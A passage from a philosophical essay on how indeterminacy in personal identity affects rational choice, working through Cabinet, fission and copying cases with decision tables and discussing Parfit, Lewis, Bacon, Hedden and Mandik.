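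Other departures from classical logic do not help Alpha. In Strong Kleene logic, which List and colleagues discuss, "either Alpha is Omega or he is not" is neither true nor false when Alpha is a borderline case. Even if this blocks the argument that he loses either way, after the buyback Alpha still has fifty dollars less for his party, and Omega still gets no riches. Those are precise facts that do not depend on the choice of logic.

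### Lewis's reconciliation

The degree theory also bears on the dispute between Parfit and those who think that identity matters. Williams works out Parfit's advice, which is to scale concern to psychological connection, for a connection of strength 0.7. With the utilities from the broker's table, Omega's years and riches together are worth 200 to whoever has them, and the years alone are worth 100. So:

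Invest: −100 + 0.7 × 200 = +40

Reject: −90 + 0.7 × 100 = −20

There is only one column, and Alpha should invest.

Parfit thought this way of caring was incompatible with caring about identity, because connection, unlike identity, comes in degrees. David Lewis replied in 1976 that identity can match connection. On his threshold theory, a person is a series of connected momentary stages. The stronger the connection between an earlier and a later stage, the more of the acceptable thresholds it meets, and so the truer it is that both belong to one person.

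According to Williams, the two degrees coincide only if connection is measured on a scale where 0 calls for no concern and 1 for full concern, and the thresholds are spread evenly over the whole scale. The earlier example with four thresholds does not meet this condition. In that example, a connection of 0.65 made survival true only to degree 0.5, whereas Parfit would scale Alpha's concern by 0.65. Lewis recognised that the match depends on the choice of scale and measure, but ordinary thought about survival hardly dictates that choice, so Alpha again has no obvious way to settle on the exact weight needed.

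Williams argues that, even with a perfect match, Lewis has shown only that "Alpha is Omega" can be true to degree 0.7, not that someone who wants good things for himself should want them for Omega 0.7 times as much. Edgington could accept the first claim and deny the second.

Williams's main argument works out what would close this gap. Let s be the value of Alpha's life before the Cabinet, g the value of what Omega will have, d the degree of connection, and c Alpha's credence that he is Omega. Someone who cares about identity counts g only if he is Omega, so the investment is worth:

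c(s + g) + (1 − c)s = s + cg

For someone who scales his concern as Parfit recommends, it is worth s + dg. If g is not zero, the two values are equal only when c = d. So if Alpha wants both to care about identity and to follow Parfit's advice, his credence that he survives must equal the degree to which it is true that he survives. Of the four theories in the table, only the degree theory fits this. Lewis never said he accepted this consequence, and Williams suspects Lewis might not have welcomed it.

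### Fission

The same approach gives a different answer when one person becomes two. In Williams's example, a teleporter malfunctions and produces two copies of Scotty, each with a full psychological connection to the original. On Lewis's theory, there were two people all along, Scotty1 and Scotty2, who shared stages until the accident. Before it happens, a broker offers Scotty a deal that will benefit only Scotty1. Scotty cares only about himself, and Williams takes it to be indeterminate which of the two "I" refers to in Scotty's thoughts.

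Suppose the deal costs Scotty a party worth 10 and gives Scotty1 a benefit worth 15. On Parfit's view, Scotty should accept, because his connection to Scotty1 is complete and his concern should not shrink. On the degree theory, Scotty is Scotty1 on half of the sharpenings, so the benefit counts for only 7.5 and he should refuse. The two views differ on every benefit worth between 10 and 20.

To match Parfit here, Scotty needs the second theory in the table, which counts a claim as true if it is true on at least one sharpening. He can then be certain that he is Scotty1 and certain that he is Scotty2, though not that he is both, and the benefit counts in full. But that theory gives the wrong result for Alpha, whose concern is supposed to shrink as the connection weakens. Williams concludes that Lewis's project can succeed in both cases only if indeterminacy calls for one attitude when connections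 are weak and another when a person divides. He is willing to accept this, and has argued elsewhere that indeterminacy need not always play the same role in thought.

This position is consistent, but the only reason to treat the two cases differently is that doing so agrees with Parfit, and Williams is agnostic about whether Parfit's advice is right. The position gives no argument for weighing the columns to someone who rejects that advice, and someone who accepts it may wonder why she should also insist that identity matters.

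### If identity does not matter

Parfit's own position is simpler, since the degree of connection enters the utilities directly. If its strength is d, the three courses of action in the buyback are worth:

Reject the investment: −90 + 100d

Invest and keep: −100 + 200d

Invest and cancel: −95 + 100d

Investing beats rejecting if d is above 0.1, and keeping beats cancelling if d is above 0.05. Weighing the columns gave the same thresholds, because the sums are identical. But here Alpha cares less about people who are less closely connected to him. Since d is neither a credence nor a degree of truth, he doesn't have to assume a hidden fact or adopt a new logic.

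This works as long as d is a definite number. But psychological connection has several components, including memory, character and plans, and it may be indeterminate how much each should count. Suppose that Omega will keep 60 per cent of Alpha's memories and none of his character. If memory makes up half of what matters, d is 0.3. If it makes up a twentieth, d is 0.03. If nothing settles which weighting is right, each gives a sharpening of what Alpha cares about, and Caprice permits him to invest on the first and cancel on the second. The sure loss then returns, even though the question of whether Alpha is Omega plays no part in the argument.

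Whether this can happen depends on how values compare when neither of two options is better and they are not equally good. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, argues for treating such comparisons as vague. On that view, it may be indeterminate whether a mind that keeps Alpha's memories is worth more to him than one that keeps his character. Williams suspects that his theory would suit indeterminacy in value, but notes that Chang argues against treating these comparisons as indeterminate. Alpha would not be safe even if Chang were right, because the repeated choices between options "on a par" that worried her can also end in a loss. Parfit's view removes one source of indeterminacy, but Alpha still needs a reason to weigh memory against character the same way both times.

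### Is it rational to care who Omega is?

Bacon would object to the broker's table itself. His chapter *Vagueness and Decision* considers how decision theory should work if some of the propositions people believe and desire are vague. According to Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, Bacon holds that it is never rational to care about a vague matter for its own sake. One may care whether a fossil is very old because of what this shows about its exact age. But someone who knows its exact age, and every other precise fact, should stop caring whether it counts as "very old", even if she is still unsure whether it does.

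According to Bacon's principle, a rational person must assign equal utility to possibilities that agree on every precise matter. The two outcomes of investing in the broker's table agree on every precise matter, down to the last particle of Omega's body, yet Alpha values one at +100 and the other at −100. On this principle, his desires are irrational. He should instead care about precise matters, such as how much Omega will remember, and each act would then have the same value in every column. This position is close to Parfit's, but the reason for it is not specific to persons.

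Spencer grants that the principle is right about many things, including pain. Suppose a sensation hurts to an exact degree, and sensations of that degree are borderline cases of pain. It would be bizarre to hope that the sensation does not count as a pain, since how much it hurts is already settled. The hope could only be about where the boundary of "pain" lies. Spencer thinks the principle is also right about friendship and beauty.

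But Spencer argues that other vague matters are different. In an example he takes from Schoenfield, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park and looks away. Looking away for one second is permissible, but looking away for five minutes is not. Suppose he looks away for 31 seconds, and this is a borderline case. Even if Darryl knows every precise fact about what he did, he may still hope that it was permissible, and we would think less of him if he did not care. Spencer says the same about whether one's beliefs are true and about which of two outcomes is morally better.

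Survival could belong with either group, though on Lewis's theory it seems to belong with pain. If Alpha knows that his connection to Omega has a strength of 0.65, and knows everything that Omega will remember and feel, then hoping to be Omega amounts to hoping that the threshold for survival is no higher than 0.65, which is an odd thing to want. But the man in Bernard Williams's example, who expects to be tortured after his mind has changed, wants to know whether the pain will be his, and he does not seem to be worrying about where a threshold lies. Like Darryl, he would not be satisfied with a complete list of the precise facts. People who think that survival consists in psychological connections can tell him that nothing further is at stake, but anyone who agrees with him has to reject Bacon's principle for survival, which restores Alpha's two columns.

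Spencer points out that Bacon's view also allows a person to care for its own sake whether a glass is at least 65.7 per cent full, but not whether it is "pretty full", even if the two necessarily coincide. So Alpha could care fully about anyone whose connection to him is at least 0.6, and not at all about anyone else. He would then value Omega's riches in full, invest, and refuse the buyback. The cut-off is as arbitrary as any sharpening, and a duplicate who chose 0.7 would spend the money on the party. But it is a fact about what Alpha wants, and as long as he keeps wanting it, the broker cannot make him pay to reverse his choice.

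## Can a mind that is repeatedly copied or modified choose coherently?

A preference protects Alpha only while he keeps it, and the Cabinet can alter what its occupant wants and remembers. This has not mattered so far, because Alpha made all his choices before he went in. But a mind that is changed many times will also have to make choices in between the changes. It may then be indeterminate whether the person who makes a later choice is the person who made an earlier one.

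### A choice on each side of the Cabinet

In an invented example, P0 enters one Cabinet and P1 comes out. P1 then enters a second Cabinet, and P2 comes out. The two Cabinets work differently, so surviving one does not settle whether a person survives the other. Before P0 goes in, a broker offers her a contract under which she pays 10 dollars and P2 receives 25. When P1 comes out, the broker offers her 5 dollars to cancel the contract, which would leave P2 with nothing. Each woman cares only about her own money.

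There are four kinds of sharpening. The table gives the results in dollars for P0, counting from the start, and for P1, counting from the moment she leaves the first Cabinet. If P0 turns the contract down, both get nothing.

| | P0, if P1 keeps | P0, if P1 cancels | P1, if she keeps | P1, if she cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are one person | +15 | −5 | +25 | +5 |
| P0 is P1, but P2 is someone else | −10 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
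| P1 is P2, but P0 is someone else | −10 | −10 | +25 | +5 |
| They are three people | −10 | −10 | 0 | +5 |

If P1 cancels, P0 is worse off than if she had refused the contract, by 5 dollars if she is P1 and by 10 if she is not, so it is determinate that she loses. In the original buyback, every sharpening included one person who had made both choices and could regret the combination. Here there may be no such person. If there are three people, P1 has collected 5 dollars that cost her nothing, and the only mistake was P0's, who paid for someone else's benefit. It is also indeterminate whether P1 has lost money overall, because she has lost 5 dollars if she is P0 and gained 5 if she is not.

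P0 can partly protect herself by looking ahead. If P1 will keep the contract with probability q, then on the sharpenings where all three are one person, the contract is worth 15q − 5(1 − q) = 20q − 5 to P0. On the other sharpenings, it loses her money whatever P1 does. Caprice therefore permits her to buy only if q is at least one quarter. Suppose the four rows have equal weight and both women follow Randomize, with no record of earlier choices. P1 keeps the contract half the time, so P0 may buy it, and she does a quarter of the time. The sure loss then occurs one time in eight.

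P0's scoreboard would prevent this if P1 had to use it. Buying is best only in the top row, so P0 crosses off the other three rows when she buys. In the top row P1 is P2, so P1 would have to keep the contract. But the scoreboard was meant to hold a person to her own earlier choices, and it is indeterminate whether P0's choice was P1's own.

### Whose record is it?

The record does not settle this, because P1 can conclude that it is hers only once she has adopted it. If she adopts it, she considers only the sharpenings that P0 left open, and on all of those P1 is P0. If she instead starts with all four rows, P0 is somebody else in two of them, and she has no obvious reason to follow a stranger's record. Both attitudes are consistent, and no further fact about the Cabinet favours one over the other.

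Some records imply that P0 is not P1. Suppose the broker had offered P0 a contract that would benefit only P1, and P0 had refused it as though she would not survive. She would have ruled out every sharpening on which she is P1. If P1 adopted that record, she would have to conclude that someone else had made it. So if people are bound only by their own choices, P1 can consistently treat P0's record as binding when P0 acted as though she would survive, but not when P0 acted as though she would not.

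Williams does not discuss choices made before and after someone goes through a Cabinet, and his wording leaves open who a record belongs to. He attaches it to a "context of action", following a model of conversation in which speakers share a record of what they have said. If P0 and P1 shared a record like this, P1 would have to keep the contract, whoever she was. But people in a conversation have a common purpose, and P0 and P1 may not. A record also could not be shared by everyone in the same situation. Williams expects duplicates of Alpha to respond to the broker differently, and if they shared a record, the first duplicate's choice would fix all the others.

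He also thinks that if someone wiped Alpha's memory, Alpha would choose afresh, although he would still be the same person. This suggests that a record lasts as long as the memory or disposition that carries it. The operator could then give P1 the record by setting the dials to preserve P0's disposition to keep the contract. This would prevent the loss, but it explains only what P1 will do, not why she should do it. If she notices the disposition and wonders whether to act on it, she cannot tell herself that she chose it, because it is indeterminate whether she did.

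Mind-making has the same difficulty. There, Alpha infers from his own investment that he will survive, on the premise that he acts rationally. P1 knows that P0 paid for the contract, but she can infer that P0 is P2 only by assuming that P0 acted rationally, and mind-making lets her assume this only about herself. She cannot assume it about everyone, because if two duplicates of P0 made opposite choices before identical adventures, no sharpening would count both choices as rational. So P1 would have to know that she was P0 before she could use P0's choice as evidence that she was P0.

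### Rationality without personal identity

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden uses puzzles about personal identity to argue that the norms of rationality should not refer to it at all. In his example, a woman called Pre enters a teletransporter in New York, which destroys her body and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre is Lefty, Righty, both or neither. Hedden argues that we can work out what Lefty should believe about, say, quantum mechanics without settling this, because only her present evidence matters.

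This conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for changing one's beliefs, which requires a person who learns E to set her new credence in a hypothesis to her earlier credence in it given E. If Lefty is Pre, the rule requires her to update from Pre's earlier credences, but if she is not, she may start from any reasonable credences, as if she had just come into existence.

One could replace identity in the rule with psychological continuity, but continuity comes in degrees. Hedden doubts that anyone can find a formula for how far Pre's credences should constrain Lefty's at each degree, and thinks any cut-off would be arbitrary. He also asks why continuity should matter at all, since it is not evidence about quantum mechanics. A scoreboard that followed continuity would face similar problems. P1 can only keep the contract or cancel it, so she cannot be 60 per cent bound. She could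 follow P0's record with probability 0.6, but then the loss would sometimes occur.

Like Moss, Hedden therefore lets earlier beliefs matter only through a person's present state of mind. He adds that she should treat her past and future opinions as she would treat other people's. His paper covers only belief, but Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, a critical review of Hedden's later book, quotes a broader version of the view, about how one rationally ought to be at a time. On that version, P0's record does not bind P1, whether or not they are the same person. We then need not settle who P1 is, but Alpha's own record no longer binds him in the original buyback either.

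Hedden does not think a sure loss over time has to be anyone's fault. He illustrates this with someone who violates conditionalization. Her credence in E is 0.5, and her credence in H on the supposition that E is 0.75, but if she learns E, her credence in H will be only 0.65. A bookmaker pays her a cent to take Bets 1 and 2 now. If E turns out to be true, he pays her another cent to take Bet 3. The bets pay as follows, in dollars:

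| | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +25 | −75 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Bet 3 | −35 | +65 | not offered |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Each bet has an expected value of zero by her credences when she takes it, so the extra cent makes it worth taking. But she loses five dollars, less a cent or two, whatever happens. Hedden compares this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Her earlier self prefers to take the first two bets, and her later self the third, whatever the other self does. Since the prisoners need not be irrational, he sees no reason to think she is.

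The comparison fits P1 better than P0. On the sharpenings where P1 is not P2, cancelling is best for P1 regardless of what P0 did. But P0's purchase pays only if P1 keeps the contract, so P0 is more like someone who lends money to a person who may not repay it. P0 could have avoided the loss on her own by refusing to buy.

People who follow Hedden's norms will usually be coherent over time, because he holds that the same evidence always requires the same beliefs. He describes a physicist who adopts four interpretations of quantum mechanics between breakfast and tea without learning anything new. On Hedden's view, the physicist is irrational only because his evidence cannot support all four. In the Cabinet, stable beliefs do not guarantee coherent choices, because Caprice permits P0 and P1 to make opposite choices even when they have the same evidence and the same set of credences. Hedden's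 principle would also forbid mind-making, which leads duplicates with the same evidence to opposite beliefs.

Christensen (2000) defends a similar view in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*. He imagines a device that finds a claim about fish on which he and another person disagree, and replaces his belief with hers. He thinks he has reason to use the device if she is better informed than he is, reason not to if she is worse informed, and no reason either way if they are equally well informed. He has no reason to keep the old belief just because it was his own. Two people can disagree about the number of trout species without either being incoherent, and on this view a person's beliefs at different times need not agree either.

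Christensen also imagines believing, on a whim, that his unborn child is a girl. Having this belief gives him no reason to keep it. Mind-making produces beliefs that are arbitrary in the same way, as P0 knows. If Christensen is right, neither she nor P1 has any reason, as far as truth is concerned, to keep P0's belief. But he sets aside practical reasons, such as the danger of changing one's mind while escaping from a burning building. His argument is therefore compatible with using a scoreboard only to prevent losses. P1 has a practical reason to use one if the loss would be hers, but whether it would be hers is also indeterminate.

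Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that norms over time withstand Hedden's objections if they govern processes. One could apply this idea to the Cabinet. Perhaps P0 pays as the first step of a plan, and P1 is still carrying out that plan on leaving the machine. Abandoning it halfway might then be a fault in the process, whoever P1 is. This would give P0's record some authority without settling whose record it is. But P1 would have to be continuing the same process, and a machine that makes survival indeterminate could easily make that indeterminate too.

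### Two copies with one record

Copying creates a further problem, because two people can start with the same record and then add to it separately. Suppose that before Alpha enters his Cabinet, he leaves his money with a trustee who cares only about how Alpha fares. The trustee goes through Hedden's teletransporter, and two copies emerge, again called Lefty and Righty, who still care only about Alpha. The broker offers Lefty the loan and Righty the investment from the earlier version of Elga's bets. Together the deals guarantee Alpha five dollars, but neither copy knows what the other is doing.

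Lefty may refuse the loan because it is a bad deal if Alpha survives, and Righty may refuse the investment because it is a bad deal if Alpha does not. If both refuse, Alpha gets nothing. Each copy has kept a consistent record, but the two records share no sharpenings, because Alpha survives on all of those left on Lefty's and on none of those left on Righty's. A single trustee with a scoreboard would have taken exactly one of the deals.

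If Alpha's survival has degree of determinacy k and the copies follow Randomize independently, the chance that both refuse is k(1 − k), the same as if Alpha chose afresh each time. The chance that both accept is also k(1 − k), so the guaranteed gain is as likely as the sure loss.

The copies could avoid refusing both offers by sharing one record and updating it after every choice. Once Righty learned that Lefty had refused the loan, she would have to accept the investment. Sharing takes time, so this fails if the copies must choose at the same moment. Then the trustee would have to decide before the copying whether both should act as if Alpha will survive. This is easy for a few related offers, but copies who may meet all sorts of offers would need something closer to a hyperplan, which the scoreboard was supposed to make unnecessary.

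Whether the copies have done anything irrational may depend on how many agents there are. Hedden, in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, points out that one agent is irrational to hold contradictory beliefs, but two agents can contradict each other without irrationality. In some puzzle cases, it is unclear whether there is one agent or several, and he proposes that there are far more agents than we might have thought. On such a view, we might count Lefty, Righty and the pair of them as three agents, and say that the pair chose badly although neither copy did. But the trustees have a simpler reason to coordinate, since both want Alpha to do well. Copies who each cared only about their own money would not have this reason.

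Selfish copies could also disagree about whether their shared record binds them. Suppose it is indeterminate whether Pre is Lefty or Righty, and before the copying she pays for something that will benefit only Lefty. In doing so, she crosses off the sharpenings on which she is Righty. Both copies remember the purchase, and their other memories and their dispositions are also exactly the same. If Lefty adopts the record, she can conclude that it is hers, but if Righty adopts it, she must conclude that it is not hers, so only Lefty can consistently treat it as her own.

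### Ten changes in a row

Even if nobody has to follow a predecessor's record, repetition makes the original buyback much more dangerous. Suppose that a mind goes through ten changes, that survival is true on half the sharpenings each time, and that a broker makes the usual two offers before each change. If the mind chooses afresh at every offer, its chance of a sure loss is one quarter per change. When the choices are independent, the chance of at least one sure loss in ten changes is

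1 − (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

The mind will suffer two and a half sure losses on average. Milder changes only delay the problem. If survival is true to degree 0.99 each time, the chance of a sure loss is just under 1 per cent per change, but the chance of at least one over a hundred changes is 63 per cent.

A separate scoreboard for each change would prevent these losses, because each pair of offers concerns only one change. But separate scoreboards can conflict. Suppose P0 owns a contract that will pay 25 dollars to P1. She sells it for 5 dollars, acting as if she will not survive the first change, and then pays 10 dollars for a contract that will pay 25 dollars to P2, acting as if she will survive both. The two deals together leave her worse off than making neither, however many changes she survives. If she survives both, she gives up 25 dollars, receives 5, pays 10 and gains 25, so she loses 5 overall.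 She also loses 5 if she survives neither change, and 30 if she survives only the first.

Using one scoreboard for all the changes would prevent this, and it need not be complicated. If ten changes raise ten unrelated yes-or-no questions about survival, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer them. But if the changes are all of one kind and grow steadily more severe, any sharpening that counts a severe change as survival must also count the milder ones as survival. The sharpenings then differ only in where they draw the line, and there are only eleven places for it: before the mildest change, after the most severe, or between two neighbours.

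The changes then form a series like the colour patches in the forced march, and Williams's model applies directly. Suppose that the eleven cut-offs have equal weight, that the mind decides about the changes in order, mildest first, and that each successor adopts the record so far. Each time someone acts as a survivor, she crosses off one cut-off. The chances of counting a change as survival are then:

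| Change | If it is considered on its own | If every earlier change counted as survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/11 | 10/11 |
| 2 | 9/11 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 6/11 | 6/7 |
| 9 | 2/11 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/2 |

The chance of counting all ten as survival is the product of the chances along the way:

10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9 × … × 1/2 = 1/11

This equals the share of sharpenings on which all ten changes are survival. As with the colour patches, the record makes a late change much more likely to count as survival, but only for a mind that has survived the earlier ones.

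Each of the eleven cut-offs has a 1/11 chance, whatever order the mind considers the changes in. If it started with the most severe change and worked backwards, it might deny survival for nine changes in a row, and it would then have only an even chance of counting the mildest as survival. Williams points out that the chances are equal because the cut-offs are given equal weight, and that other weights would produce different chances.

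The model also assumes that each successor adopts the record, which is easiest to justify while everyone acts as a survivor. Suppose the mind counts four changes as survival and then acts as if the fifth will end its life. The successor who emerges from the fifth change can conclude from the record that she is a new person. If she starts again with all eleven cut-offs, she counts the sixth change as survival with chance 5/11, although it is more severe than the one her predecessor treated as fatal. If she had kept the old record, the chance would have been zero. No sharpening supports both her judgement and her predecessor's. But if she is a new person, the two judgements belong to different people, so their conflict does not make her incoherent.

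### One notch at a time

Small changes can also lead someone to a result they would never have chosen in one step. Warren Quinn gave the best-known example in 1990. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Every week he may move up one setting in return for 10,000 dollars, but he can never move down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so moving up always seems worthwhile. At the highest settings, though, he is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to be back at zero. Quinn thought the man should pick a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step would look attractive when he got there. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman later argued that the man's goal of a life without much pain is vague, so no single step defeats it. In their view, he may take many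 steps and must stop somewhere, but no particular stopping point is required.

A similar case is possible with survival. Suppose a woman stands in front of the Cabinet, whose dial has 1,000 notches. At zero she will definitely survive, and at 1,000 she definitely will not. The broker pays her a small sum for every notch she turns the dial up, and she can spend the money before she goes in. She cannot turn the dial back, and the offers end when she first refuses. The payments together are worth less to her than the years she would lose. There are 1,000 equally weighted sharpenings, each of which draws the line between survival and death at a different notch.

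At any given notch, 999 of the 1,000 sharpenings favour turning the dial, either because the notch is harmless or because she is already doomed and may as well have the money. If she follows Randomize and starts afresh at every notch, her chance of going all the way is

(999/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

It would then be determinate that she had sold her life for less than it was worth to her. A scoreboard prevents this, because each notch she accepts rules out the sharpening on which that notch is fatal. After she accepts 999 notches, only one sharpening is left. The last notch is fatal on that sharpening, so she must refuse it. She is equally likely to stop at any of the 1,000 notches.

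The scoreboard therefore makes her stop, as Quinn recommended, without requiring her to choose a stopping point in advance, but it does not ensure that she stops at a sensible place. If she refuses the 900th notch, she survives on only about a tenth of the original sharpenings. Under mind-making, she is still certain that she will survive, because the only sharpening she has not ruled out puts the line exactly where she stopped. The pessimist who never invests would not have turned the dial at all.

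### Copying as a survival strategy

Minds that count copying as survival might become common whether or not they are right. Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, considers people who could scan their brains, destroying them in the process, and run the scans as software. He finds the arguments for and against their survival equally compelling, and he is inclined to think neither side can win. The answer may be unknowable, or the dispute may be merely verbal. So he asks what happens to people who hold each view.

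In Mandik's example, Mary believes she can survive as a copy, so she makes backups. The backups share her belief, or at least have a state that affects behaviour in the same way, and they make further backups. Bob does not believe he could survive this way, so he makes none. A disaster that kills Bob may leave many of Mary's copies intact, and her view spreads while his dies out. Mandik calls Mary "metaphysically daring" because she takes this risk without knowing that she will survive.

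Minds that are daring about how little detail a copy needs can also make more copies. Mandik cites an estimate that a human brain contains 10¹⁵ bits of information. Another estimate puts a file of someone's mannerisms, memories, beliefs and attitudes at about 8 × 10¹² bits. Someone who thought the file was enough could store about 125 copies in the space needed for one full copy of the brain. In some of the artificial-life simulations he describes, small programs came to outnumber larger ones for the same reason. If minds evolved in this way, each generation might count a slightly cruder copy as survival, and the last generation might be something the first would never have accepted as itself.

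Such minds would also profit from the contract that the broker offered P0. If everyone in a line of copies counts the next as herself, P0 buys the contract, P1 keeps it, and the line gains 15 dollars. A line whose members think that every change ends a life refuses the contract and gains nothing, while a line that buys it and then cancels loses 5 dollars. Competition could therefore produce minds that keep their predecessors' agreements. They would be coherent because such minds had multiplied, even if rationality did not require coherence.

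Mandik leaves it open whether this advantage is a reason to believe that one would survive. He suggests that people who hope for such a future could see their hope as similar to wanting their descendants to flourish, their ideas to last or their team to win. But a person can want these things without believing that she will be there to enjoy them. The comparisons also don't help Alpha, who cares only about what happens to himself and so needs to know whether any of the thousand prosperous copies would be him before he pays for them.
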